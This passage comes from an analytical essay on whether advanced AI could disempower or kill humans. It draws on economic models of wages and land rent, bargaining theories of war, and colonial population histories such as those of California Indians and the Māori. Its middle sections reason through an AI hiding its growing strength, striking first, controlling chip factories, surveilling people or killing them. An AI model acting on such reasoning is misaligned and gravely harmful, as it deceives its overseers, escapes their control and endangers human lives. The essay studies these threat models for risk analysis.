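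The essay *on comparative advantage and agi* also argues that no law of economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. It notes that people keep far fewer horses than they did before the car. Automation did raise average wages over the last two centuries, but Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* questions whether that record would apply to a technology that could replace workers in every task. Wages could also fall if investors stopped paying for the tools that people use. A lorry driver earns very little without a lorry, and an investor might prefer to buy one that drives itself.

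### When rent grows faster than income

People could be priced out of land even while their incomes were growing very quickly. Suppose someone's income starts at 50 times the yearly rent of the land that feeds them. Their income grows by 15 per cent a year and the rent by 20 per cent. After *n* years their income is 50 × (1.15 ÷ 1.20)^*n* times the rent. It falls to exactly the rent when

*n* = ln 50 ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 1.15) ≈ 92 years

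After 50 years the person would still earn about six times the rent. By the time rent caught up with their income, that income would have grown almost 400,000-fold, and they could buy huge amounts of anything that took little land to make. Someone who looked only at income would see no sign of trouble until near the end.

Starting with an income of 500 times the rent would make the margin last only 54 years longer. Better farming would add only about 16 years each time it halved the land needed to feed a person. The gap between the growth rates of rent and income matters much more. If rent grew by 16 per cent instead of 20, the margin would last about 450 years, and if income kept up with rent, it would last indefinitely.

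These growth rates are invented, and no large economy has ever grown this fast for long. But one would expect this pattern if the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, landowners received a constant share of it, and everyone else's share shrank. It could not happen if governments taxed the AI economy and kept people's incomes growing as fast as land rents.

The result reverses if people own the land. Someone who owns the plot that feeds them can eat what it grows, however much an AI company would pay for the land. If they rented out a second plot, the rent would always be enough to rent a similar one. If humans owned all the land and rented it to AI companies, rapid growth would make humans richer. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, the resource's owners always receive the same share of output, so their total income would grow as fast as the economy.

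Human ownership of land would not protect every individual. Most people own no farmland, and those who do could sell it, lose it to debt or divide it among too many children. Human landowners could also grow rich from AI tenants while other humans starved. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. A society could treat land the same way. All of this relies on laws that protect people's property or their claim to an income, and on somebody willing to enforce those laws for people who have no power.

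### Would people let it happen?

In 2024 Critch estimated a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth to AI, with the last of them dying between 2040 and 2050 in most such cases. Together these estimates put the chance of extinction at 85 per cent, and at about 77 per cent if the first systems did not destroy humanity.

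Critch calls the gradual process "industrial dehumanization". He expects industries to automate one after another until they can sustain an economy without people, who then die from pollution, lack of resources, armed conflict or some combination. He thinks this would happen partly because between 1 and 10 per cent of people would accept it, and would gain power as it went on. He bases this estimate largely on conversations with AI developers, some of whom told him that AI should replace humanity. Those conversations are some evidence that such people exist, but very weak evidence that they would gain power.

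The 85 per cent figure is also a personal judgement, and much higher than most people who work on these risks would give. Fifty-nine leaders and researchers in the field answered a survey in February 2026, and their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, even though it covers more outcomes and another fifty years than the 85 per cent figure. The scenarios Critch published with Tsimerman in 2025 describe what could happen and do not revise his forecast.

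One reply to Critch is that most wealth and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If the process took decades, they could tax the machines, reserve land for food or ban the worst pollution. They would mainly have to agree that the danger was real and agree on policies that would work, and AI might help them do both. This is a good reply as long as those people keep their power. A population that could still vote would be unlikely to tolerate hunger for long in a rich economy.

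It is less convincing if people lose their influence well before they notice any hardship. In the land example, they would get richer for decades, and by the time food was hard to afford they might no longer be able to change the rules. Protection could also be expensive. Korinek and Suh find that a government could keep wages growing by holding back automation. The country would give up little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output that full automation could produce, and it might fall far behind its rivals.

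Critch proposes strengthening industries that specifically serve humans, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. Critics have asked how people could keep such industries going with no economic, political or military power, and whether machine industries would leave them any resources. Critch agrees that people would have to keep some economic or political power over the machines. If so, his proposal is more a way to avoid disempowerment than a way to survive it.

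### Can machines do without people yet?

Machines cannot crowd people out while they still need people to build and run them, as they clearly do in late 2026. More than three billion people have jobs, around 160 million of them in the United States, and most American firms still tell the Census Bureau they do not use AI. Firms that do use it often automate parts of a job and keep the worker. AI can write software and do much other office work, but people still run the mines, build power stations, repair roads and operate the factories that make computer chips. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

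Physical work may take longest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, can take machines far more computing power than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time. They could do so indefinitely if the supply of computing power stopped growing, or if machines could never do the work at all. But if the tasks need a finite amount and the supply keeps growing, the high requirement only delays full automation.

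*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion for a different reason. It argues that AI will produce work faster than people can check it, so checking will become the bottleneck and humans "will indeed be missed". People would still set goals, verify results and accept legal liability. This is plausible while AI works for human customers, who have good reason to want someone they trust to inspect a bridge or a new drug. Human approval would be much less useful if machines mainly supplied other machines.

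## When would a stronger group gain by killing a weaker one?

A ruler that cared only about its own interests might gain by killing people who produced nothing and threatened nobody if they received income it wanted, or if they might become dangerous later. Otherwise it could ignore them, so uselessness alone isn't a motive for killing. Rising rents or a ruined climate could still kill people whom nobody wanted dead.

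### Killing for a larger share

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) treat massacre as a calculation by people in power. They leave hatred aside and work out when a ruling group would be richer if it had fewer opponents. Their earlier working paper of the same name (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) contains a simpler form of the model.

The model has two groups, one of which holds the government. People in both groups work and pay taxes. The government also receives resource rents, for example from oil. Events happen in this order:

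1. The group out of power decides whether to rebel.
2. If it rebels, each group chooses how much to spend on fighting. Its chance of winning is its share of the total spending.
3. The winner, or the existing government if nobody rebelled, divides up the government's revenue and decides how many of the other group to kill.

Each group wants to maximize its own members' income after the cost of fighting. The winners would like to keep all the revenue, but they have to give each loser at least a fraction *λ* of an equal share. They might have to do this because they fear another rebellion, have some commitment to democracy, or face foreign governments that insist on it. If the killing passed a certain limit, foreign powers would intervene by force.

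Call the size of the winning group *S*, the losing group *W* and the whole population *N*. Each person produces *b*, the government taxes output at a rate *t*, and natural resources bring in *E*. If the winners kill *M* people, their total income is

(1 − *t*)*bS* + [1 − *λ*(*W* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *M*)] × [*tb*(*N* − *M*) + *E*]

The winners keep (1 − *t*)*bS* from their own work, and the rest is their part of the government's revenue. Every death increases their share of that revenue but also means one taxpayer fewer. One more death therefore changes their income by

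*λSE* ÷ (*N* − *M*)² − (1 − *λ*)*tb*

When a stronger group kills members of a weaker one, it gains the resource income that would have gone to them but loses the tax it would have collected from them and kept. If there is no resource income, each death only costs the stronger group money. The model therefore predicts more killing where resource rents are large, where labour produces little, and where rulers have to share revenue by group size. The last prediction implies that pressing a bad government to treat a minority more fairly could make a massacre more profitable.

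Ignoring other costs, a government gains by killing the whole losing group if *λ* is larger than the fraction of its revenue that comes from taxing people's output. A government that gets half its revenue from such taxes and has to give the losers 40 per cent of an equal share (*λ* = 0.4) would lose money by killing them. If AI took over most of the work and those taxes fell to 5 per cent of revenue, it would gain. As human work becomes worthless, almost any guaranteed share gives the government a motive to kill the people who receive it.

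### Two groups of fifty

Suppose two groups of 50 people share rents of 100 by headcount, so each group gets 50. The stronger group also profits from the weaker group's labour. If it kills everyone in the weaker group, it gains their 50 in rents but loses that profit. Ignoring other costs, it gains overall if the profit is less than 50, or 1 per person killed.

Whether the stronger group gains from killing depends on how many people it can kill. If it makes a profit of 0.8 from each living member of the weaker group, killing 25 of them raises its rents from 50 to about 67 but loses 20 in profit, which leaves it worse off. Killing all 50 adds 50 in rents and loses 40 in profit. The group breaks even between 37 and 38 deaths, so if foreign governments would step in after 30, it does best to kill nobody. Esteban and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model, where the winners kill either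 no one or as many as they can.

A tiny elite would gain far less from killing some of the other people than from killing all of them. If one person shared the rents equally with 99 others, killing 50 of them would raise that person's income only from 1 unit to 2, because the other survivors would take most of what the dead had received. Killing all 99 would raise it to 100. Past elites could hardly have killed everyone else, since they needed other people to do the killing and to work for them afterwards.

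Growth doesn't remove the motive to kill if everyone keeps an equal share of the rents. If AI raised the rents from 100 to 10,000, each of the 100 people would receive 100, and killing the weaker group would still double the stronger group's income from rents. If each member of the weaker group received a fixed payment of 1, killing them would save 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. A fixed payment therefore gives a rich group much less reason to kill, but it could leave the people who receive it unable to afford land and food as rents rose. AI systems that counted as members of the stronger group could increase its share without killing anyone, by copying themselves. If the group grew from 50 members to 4,950, the weaker group's share would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

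If the weaker group has no claim on the rents, the stronger group can't increase its share by killing it. But the weaker group may still starve without that income, so the claim that keeps its members fed also gives the stronger group a motive to kill them.

There is good reason to doubt that this would often happen to people who had lost all power, because in the model something forces the rulers to share but does not stop them from killing. If the rulers could stop paying, they would not need to kill. In most countries the law against murder is much stronger than any right to an income, so rulers who escaped the law would probably cut the payments first. The motive to kill is most plausible where rulers follow a rule about shares very literally, or where outsiders can see who gets the money but cannot protect the people receiving it.

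### Does this fit actual massacres?

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on countries and on individual ethnic groups. They report in the 2015 article that oil, gas and diamonds and the model's other main factors were related to mass killing as they expected. The group-level tests can show which groups within a country are most at risk, whereas a comparison of countries cannot show whether the victims were people whose share the government stood to gain.

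Esteban and colleagues also count mass killings in 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of the 23 wars between states. If wars between states had carried the same one-in-three risk, the chance of finding none in 23 would be about one in 10,000. Their explanation is that the losers of a civil war go on living under the same government as the winners and so have a claim on its budget, which a defeated foreign population does not.

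Sharing may not explain this difference. The usual definition of a mass killing requires at least 50,000 civilian deaths, and civil wars tend to last longer, which leaves more time to reach that number. Powell notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, whereas wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. Starting the count in 1960 also leaves out the Korean War, which included mass killings, and the Second World War. Germany killed millions of Soviet civilians in that war, partly because it wanted their land and grain, even though they had no claim on the German budget.

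Darfur, in western Sudan, is the working paper's main example. From 2003, militias backed by the government killed between 70,000 and 400,000 of Darfur's roughly 6.5 million people and drove about 1.8 million from their homes. At the time, productivity was very low, Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. This fits the model, though many poor countries with oil have not done anything similar.

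Far more people lost their homes in Darfur than died. Esteban and colleagues' model treats expulsion and killing alike, because both reduce a group's numbers. Their results are therefore evidence about when rulers want to get rid of people, and only partly about when they want to kill them. Refugees usually survive if another country takes them in, but if AI controlled the whole world, the people it expelled might have nowhere to go.

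The statistical evidence has other limits. Earlier findings about resources and ethnic divisions heavily inspired the model, so its fit with them is not an independent test. The results can also depend on the method. Earlier researchers found that autocracies commit more mass killings than democracies, but in the 2010 tests this link was no longer significant after adjusting for past killings and for some of the factors that earlier studies left out. As with the oil states, every government in the data still needed people to work and fight for it.

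### Attacking before it is too late

A group may also attack because it fears what will happen once it is weaker. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one partly because of the commitment problem, which also helps explain why elites granted the vote. The declining side cannot rely on the other side's promises, so it has a reason to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

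Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it do as it liked in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have been willing to promise restraint to avoid a war, but the promise was not worth making because it would obviously have been unenforceable. Fearon stresses that this kind of war doesn't require either side to be greedy or to misunderstand the other. The declining side fears the terms on which it will have to live in peace, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

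Powell turns this into a calculation. Imagine that humans and an AI share an income of 1 each year, and both value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's. All income from now on is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. A war destroys 30 per cent of that, and the winner takes the rest. Humans have a 0.5 chance of winning now, but only a 0.01 chance from next year.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 0.7 × 20 = 7. If they accept peace, the AI can give them at most the whole income of 1 this year. From next year it will offer only enough to stop them fighting, which will then be worth 0.01 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.14, or about 0.13 today. Peace therefore gives humans at most about 1.13. They would do much better to fight, even though they are as likely to lose as to win.

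The AI would also expect 7 from a war now. Both sides would do better with a permanent equal split, which would give each of them 10. They fight anyway because the AI cannot bind itself to keep sharing once humans are weak.

The result depends heavily on who sets the terms later. If humans could make the offers every year, and the AI accepted anything at least as good as war, peace would be worth about 6.83 to the humans. They would still fight, but they would choose peace if war destroyed 31 per cent of the value instead of 30.

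How quickly humans lose strength also matters. If the AI sets the later terms, humans who now have an even chance of winning would do better to fight if that chance will fall by more than about five percentage points in the next year. If humans set the terms, they would do better to fight only if it will fall to about 2 per cent or less. Slowing the shift therefore makes war less likely, as would any credible way for the AI to limit its own power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. An AI might similarly agree to leave people in charge of the power stations it runs on.

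People might also hand over power without fighting ever looking worthwhile. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. As long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly, every new demand is just small enough for the weaker side to accept, so it keeps conceding and never fights. War becomes certain only if one concession changes the balance abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, where war destroys 30 per cent of the value, that concession would have to change the chance of winning by at least 43 percentage points. Gradual disempowerment looks much more like the series of small concessions, though handing over command of an army would be more like giving up the pass.

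### Why the AI might strike first

If humans have a reason to attack while they can, an AI that understands this has a reason to attack first. Fearon compares this kind of problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The threat of punishment often helps people cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

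A large advantage to striking first can rule out any stable peace. Suppose each side would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 25 per cent of the time if the other did. If a war destroyed 30 per cent of the value at stake, each side would need at least 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5 per cent of the income to accept peace, so together they would need 105 per cent. Peace becomes possible again if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by less than about 43 percentage points.

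Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 thought that attacking first mattered a great deal, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to states racing to build AI far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. In such a war, people would be attacking other people, possibly while humans still controlled the AI.

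An AI might avoid a war by hiding how strong it was becoming, since people who don't realise they are losing power have no reason to attack. But secrecy can also cause wars. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew much more about both armies than the Russians did. It could not prove its strength without giving away its plans, and Russian leaders refused to make real concessions to a country they thought they could easily beat. People who underestimated an AI might likewise refuse a compromise they would have accepted if they had known how strong it was.

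All of this explains why a fight might start, but not why the winner would kill everyone on the losing side. In Powell's model one side eliminates the other, but in practice the winner only needs the loser to be unable to fight again. States have often achieved that by disarming their enemies. Humans who attacked an AI might lose their weapons, laboratories and data centres but survive. Many people would probably die in the fighting, but extinction would require the AI to keep killing after it had won.

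### When the weaker side is harmless

The motive for war was that the balance of power was about to change, so it weakens once the change has happened and one side can hardly win. By next year in the example, the AI has a 0.99 chance of victory, so it could expect 0.99 × 0.7 × 20 = 13.86 from attacking. If it instead stays at peace and gives humans just enough to stop them fighting, it keeps 19.86. Attacking would leave it 6 worse off, which is the amount the war would destroy.

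A war against people who could barely resist would probably destroy much less than 30 per cent of everything. In the model, the AI's gain from peace equals the amount war would destroy, so that gain could become very small. A minor drawback of keeping people alive, such as having to guard against any remaining threat, might then outweigh it.

Powell describes the continuing cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. A state may prefer to fight if paying for an army to deter its enemy would cost more in the long run than trying to remove the threat. Suppose that guarding against humans costs an AI 0.01 a year. If the AI values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, as before, guarding them for ever costs 0.2, so eliminating them makes sense only if it costs less than that, including the risk that it goes wrong. If the AI valued next year's income at 99.9 per cent of this year's,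 guarding them would cost 10. A more patient AI would therefore have a much stronger reason to remove the threat, but it would also put a higher value on any lasting benefit from having people around.

The most serious threat from people without armies is probably that they might build a rival AI. A small number of skilled people with enough computing power might be able to do this without a mass uprising, and the rival might have different goals. It could threaten even an AI that human soldiers could not. Even a very small chance of losing control of everything might justify a large effort by the AI to prevent it.

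That effort would not require killing people. Building advanced AI takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity and equipment that is hard to hide. An AI that controlled the chip factories and the large data centres would remove most of the danger, and it could watch the few people who knew how to start again. Knowledge is harder to destroy than hardware, so the AI might have to keep watching for generations. But this would probably take very little of the output of an economy run by advanced AI, and the AI would do much of the surveillance anyway to protect itself from other AI systems.

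Killing most people could also make the remaining threat worse. An attack that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million survivors with strong reason to build or support a rival AI. An AI would have to kill nearly everyone who could ever rebuild the technology to remove the threat this way. The possibility of a rival therefore seems a better reason to disarm people and control their technology than to exterminate them. The case for extermination would be stronger if the AI could kill everyone quickly, or if it could not reliably monitor them.

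But losing a war has not always made people safe. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, observe that groups in power carry out mass killings, typically at the end of civil wars. The victims had often lost the war, but they still had a claim on the country's wealth, and they or their children might rebel again. People also fight harder when they expect to be massacred if they lose. An AI that wanted people to surrender would therefore have some reason to convince them that they would be safe afterwards, which is the commitment problem again.

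### Could an AI do without people?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI might destroy itself if it killed everyone too early. The group was replying to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has described a scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead at the same moment. People still run the power stations that AI depends on, and its specialised chips last only about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with key steps in different countries. Many of the necessary skills exist only in the heads of experienced engineers, and other organisations have found them difficult to copy.

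An AI might work out how to do all this for itself. AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its future on untested skills unless it practised first, and that people would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. Capable robot hands would help, but the AI would also need the skill to use them, since most people have good hands and still couldn't make a computer chip. The AI could also persuade or force people with the right skills to work for it until it had learned, but it would need many people in many countries to cooperate.

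The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive. Some people commit murder knowing they will die too, and an AI might do the same. But AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power or resources, so the usual argument for expecting it to kill everyone would also be weaker.

A reader of the post objected that AI Impacts had overstated these problems because it had not seriously tried to work out how an AI would solve them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long. The criticism is fair, because an AI with a stock of spare parts, or one that could run on fewer chips for a while, might not need a complete supply chain from the first day. The need for people would also protect only those with useful skills and the people who support them, and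 only until machines could replace them.

Killing every human would also be very difficult, because people are widely scattered and adapt to circumstances that nobody planned for. In a 2025 study, researchers at the American research organisation RAND could not identify a scenario in which AI would definitely cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out. They concluded that an AI would have to intend to cause extinction and be able to keep operating without human help, among other things. An AI whose goal was only safety or wealth could stop killing long before everyone was dead. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors is therefore some protection against extinction, but billions of people might still die.

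The danger during the transition would depend largely on whether AI stopped needing people while they could still threaten it. If robots took decades longer than software to replace human workers, an AI might already have controlled the world's weapons and computing power for years by the time it could do without people, and it would have little reason to kill them for its own security. If self-sufficient factories came before that control, people might for a time still be able to shut the AI down or build a rival after it no longer needed them, and it would gain the most from killing them then.

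## What happened to conquered peoples whose labour was not wanted?

European settlers often conquered people whose labour they did not need. The settlers wanted land for farms, sheep or mines, and they brought relatives, convicts, slaves or indentured workers to do the work. AI might put everyone in something like the position of the people who already lived there, who produced little that the settlers needed and occupied land that the settlers wanted.

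In the best-known account, *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the historian Wolfe (2006) argues that colonisers who come for land try to get rid of the inhabitants, while those who come for labour have a reason to keep them. He calls the first tendency the logic of elimination. In an earlier book he wrote that in a settler colony "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous".

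Wolfe's clearest example is the way Americans classified people by ancestry, using rules that suited the people who made them. An enslaved woman's child belonged to her owner, so each birth made the owner richer, and Americans came to count anyone with a known African ancestor as Black. A Native American birth meant another person with a claim to land, and officials tended to count people of mixed ancestry as less Indian.

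Wolfe uses "elimination" to mean not only killing people but also driving them off their land, taking their children, converting them, breaking up land they held in common, and encouraging intermarriage until nobody counts as native any more. A people could be eliminated in this sense while nearly all its members were alive and well, so Wolfe is not claiming that unwanted people die out. He also separates elimination from genocide, and notes that native society in Fiji accommodated the settlers and their economy, though not without harm.

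### Eight populations compared

Historians estimate most early populations from later censuses, church records or the number of people the land could feed, so one historian's figure can be several times another's.

| People | What the conquerors wanted | Use of their labour | Before conquest | Lowest point | Recent number | Main causes of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians, from 1803 | Land for sheep | Very little | 3,000–15,000 | 47 at the government settlement in 1847, plus families elsewhere | About 30,000 | Violence, abduction and loss of land, then disease in exile; historians dispute the shares |
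| California Indians, 1846–1873 | Gold and land | Forced labour for some | About 150,000 in 1846, perhaps 310,000 in 1769 | About 16,000 in 1900 | At least 630,000 Native Americans, many from peoples elsewhere | Disease and hunger, with killing and forced labour |
| Herero and Nama, 1904–1908 | Land and cattle, but also labour | Yes, before and after the war | Herero 35,000–100,000; Nama about 20,000 | Herero about 15,000 and Nama about 10,000 in 1911 | Roughly 200,000 Herero and over 100,000 Nama | Killing, thirst and prison camps; disease mainly in the camps |
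| Māori, from 1840 | Land | Some, through trade and later wages | About 100,000 in 1769 | 39,000–46,000 in 1896 | About 932,000 | Mostly disease, made worse by loss of land; war killed fewer |
| Fijians, from 1874 | Land for cotton and sugar | Little on plantations | 135,000–200,000 | About 84,000 in 1921 | Over 500,000 | Mostly disease |
| Indigenous Peruvians, from 1532 | Silver, tribute and labour | Heavy | 4–15 million | About 600,000 in 1620, possibly fewer a century later | About 6 million | Mostly disease, made worse by war and forced labour |
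| Moriori of the Chatham Islands, from 1835 | Land | As slaves | About 1,700 | 101 in 1862 | About 1,000 | Killing, slavery and disease |
| Enslaved Africans in the Americas | Labour | Total | About 10.7 million landed alive | No single low point | Around 200 million people of African descent | Overwork, hunger and disease, mostly on sugar plantations |

None of these peoples died out, but the Māori and the Fijians lost around half their population and most of the others lost over 80 per cent. Peruvians, whose labour the Spanish badly wanted, lost a larger share than the Māori. Smallpox and measles killed people whether or not anyone wanted their labour, so this comparison doesn't refute Wolfe. Testing his thesis requires looking at what the conquerors did on purpose.

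Tasmania fits the thesis well. British settlers filled the grasslands with sheep from the 1820s, and in the war that followed they killed perhaps 600 to 1,000 Aboriginal people and lost more than 200 of their own. By 1835 the government had moved nearly all the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where most of them died of disease. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with seal hunters on other islands. The hunters had abducted many of these women.

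British planters in Fiji did not get native labour or most of the land, and the Fijians survived. Measles killed about 40,000 of them in 1875, the year after their chiefs ceded the islands to Britain. But the first resident governor banned the sale of Fijian land and discouraged plantation work, and the colony brought in about 60,000 indentured workers from India instead. He had only a few thousand Europeans to please, and he needed the chiefs, who could run the islands far more cheaply than British officials could. The Fijians were therefore useful to the British for reasons that had little to do with their labour.

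### California

According to the USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, an account of a lecture by a leading historian of these events, California had only 13,000 to 14,000 non-Indian residents before the gold rush. These settlers relied on Indians to work their fields and herd their cattle, and some Indians married into settler families or took part in politics. After gold was discovered in 1848, newcomers raised the non-Indian population to more than 360,000 by 1860, and they could do the work themselves or hire one another.

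California therefore comes closer than most cases to showing what happens when people stop being needed, because the same people in the same place became replaceable within a few years. Their treatment got much worse almost at once. But other things changed too. The newcomers wanted the goldfields, many arrived hating Indians, and California passed from Mexican to American rule.

In December 1849, Indians near Clear Lake killed two ranchers who had enslaved and starved them. Over the next five months, soldiers and vigilantes killed at least 1,000 Indians in revenge. Some of the first victims were farm and ranch workers in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. Their employers presumably wanted them alive, but that did little to protect them from other settlers who had no use for them. The authorities arrested eight of the vigilantes, but the state supreme court released them on bail and nobody prosecuted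 them.

The new state of California then took part in the killing. Its legislature barred Indians from voting, serving on juries and giving evidence in court. In 1851 the governor announced that a "war of extermination" would continue until the Indians were extinct. The state borrowed money to pay militias, and according to Blakemore, a journalist writing for History.com, it spent about $1.7 million on the killings. Congress later paid many of the bills. On the last day of 1854, 116 militiamen attacked a gathering of Tolowa Indians, killing hundreds and suffering one casualty.

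Settlers went on using Indian labour throughout. The encyclopaedia article *California genocide* gives estimates that settlers forced 10,000 to 27,000 Indians to work, including 4,000 to 7,000 children. In 1860 the legislature made it legal to indenture Indians. On the Round Valley reservation, workers received 480 to 910 calories a day, and later 160 to 390, although the reservation had hundreds of cattle. An adult doing physical work needs well over 2,000. Whoever set those rations either meant to kill the workers or didn't care whether they lived.

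Madley, in *An American Genocide*, estimates that the Indian population fell by about 120,000 between 1846 and 1873, from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000. He counts between 9,492 and 16,094 killings of Indians in those years, and about 370 massacres. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians over the same years. Sherburne Cook put the number of Indians killed lower, at 4,300, and Gary Anderson put it at no more than 2,000. The killings Madley counts equal between 8 and 13 per cent of the population decline, and those Cook counts equal about 4 per cent.

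Violence and dispossession clearly contributed to many deaths that are on no list of killings, including deaths from disease. Hungry people die more easily of disease, and malnutrition on the reservations led to more miscarriages and stillbirths. People who fled the militias lost their stores of food and often died of cold. Nobody has a reliable way to count these deaths.

The population kept falling, to about 16,000 by 1900, according to *California genocide*. The state had wanted to exterminate the Indians and had money, soldiers and public support for it, but it did not finish. Some Indians hid in country that nobody else wanted, some worked on ranches, and others passed as Mexican. The settlers also had less reason to keep killing once they had the land and the remaining Indians could do them little harm. This fits the earlier reasoning about weaker sides that have become harmless, though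 the Indians became harmless only after about four in five of them were gone.

### The Māori

The Māori also lived on land that settlers wanted, but they were much harder to displace. In 1840 there were about 40 Māori for every European in New Zealand, according to Pool and Kukutai's *Taupori Māori*, and many owned muskets. That year more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed the Māori their land, while the Māori text promised the chiefs continuing authority. By about 1860 there were as many Europeans as Māori, and after 1874 the Māori were less than a tenth of the population.

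During the New Zealand wars of the 1860s, Britain and the colonial government deployed as many as 18,000 troops. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori in trenches repelled an assault by about 1,700 troops. Other Māori were useful to the government because they fought on its side. The government eventually won and confiscated huge areas of land, but the Māori king and his followers kept settlers out of a large part of the North Island until the 1880s. Settlers could take Māori land, but trying to exterminate the Māori would have been extremely expensive.

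War killed far fewer Māori than disease did. About 2,000 died in the wars against the British and their allies, whereas the Māori population fell by about 18,000 between 1858 and 1896. Before 1840 Māori tribes had also fought one another with their new muskets. Pool and Kukutai estimate that about 4,000 Māori died each year from all causes between 1810 and 1840, and that warfare directly or indirectly caused about 700 of these deaths. New diseases such as influenza and measles caused most of the harm. Scattered settlement slowed their spread, and the Māori improved their diet by quickly adopting pigs and potatoes.

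Losing land also killed people, but more slowly. When Māori in a region lost their land, child deaths there rose sharply and took several decades to fall. Forty per cent of Māori girls born in the 1890s died before their first birthday. Waatea News' *Massive assault on Maori counted* (2015) reports that Pool criticised historians who blame Māori for their poverty, because the land they lost was also the capital behind their businesses.

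Historians differ on how much disease and government policy each contributed to the decline in the Māori population. *Māori Population Decline*, on the website New Zealand Wars, argues that the government could have protected Māori communities after the fighting but made the decline worse by taking more land. *Māori population change*, in the country's official encyclopaedia, Te Ara, says the population fell fastest between 1840 and 1860, by up to 30 per cent. Most of that fall came before the main wars and confiscations, so taking land after the wars can explain only part of the decline, though it probably delayed the recovery.

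Many settlers expected the Māori to die out. In 1856 the politician Isaac Featherston said Europeans had a duty to "smooth down" the dying pillow of the race, and in 1881 the scientist Alfred Newman wrote that its disappearance was hardly a matter for regret. The Māori politician James Carroll predicted in 1891 that the decline would stop, and it did within a few years. Many New Zealanders kept believing the Māori were dying out until the 1930s, by which time the Māori population had been growing for a generation.

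The lowest census count of Māori came in 1896. *'Improving' the Māori* (Riddell 2000) gives 39,854 people whom the enumerators described as Māori and another 5,762 whom they called "half-castes", so the lowest figure depends on whether the second group is included. By then many survivors had some immunity to the new diseases. In the early twentieth century Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck ran health programmes in the villages, and the welfare state later helped a great deal. In the 1950s the Māori population grew by more than 4 per cent a year from births alone, about as fast as any population can.

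Stats NZ's *More People Identifying With Māori Ethnicity* puts the Māori population at about 932,000 in June 2025, or 18 per cent of the country. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) explains that people choose their own ethnicity in these figures and can name more than one, which the 1896 census did not allow. Some of the growth therefore reflects intermarriage and a change in how officials count, but the birth and death figures show that most of the recovery was real.

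The Māori also regained political influence, though much later. They had held reserved seats in Parliament since 1867, but too few for their numbers. In 1975 thousands joined a march to Parliament over land, and the government set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. Tribes have since won compensation and some land. In the 2026 election Te Pāti Māori, an indigenous party, won five of the seven Māori seats, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori voters halted Government's trajectory, says Debbie Ngarewa-Packer* (2026). The three governing parties fell one seat short of a majority, which Te Pāti Māori's co-leader largely credited to Māori turnout.

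The Māori population began to grow about eighty years before the government took the treaty seriously. California's Indian population also began to recover while it had hardly any political power. Apparently a conquered people can grow again without regaining much control. It may be enough for the conquerors to stop taking what the people live on and for the worst epidemics to pass. But by the 1890s the Māori had members of Parliament and a minister in the cabinet, so they had considerable influence.

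### Did being useful keep people alive?

Conquerors did not always protect people whose labour they wanted. In most of the Americas, enslaved people died faster than they had children. Traders landed about a million Africans in Jamaica and shipped some of them on elsewhere, but only about 310,000 enslaved people lived there when slavery ended in 1834. While the trade lasted, many planters found it cheaper to buy another adult than to feed a mother and raise her child.

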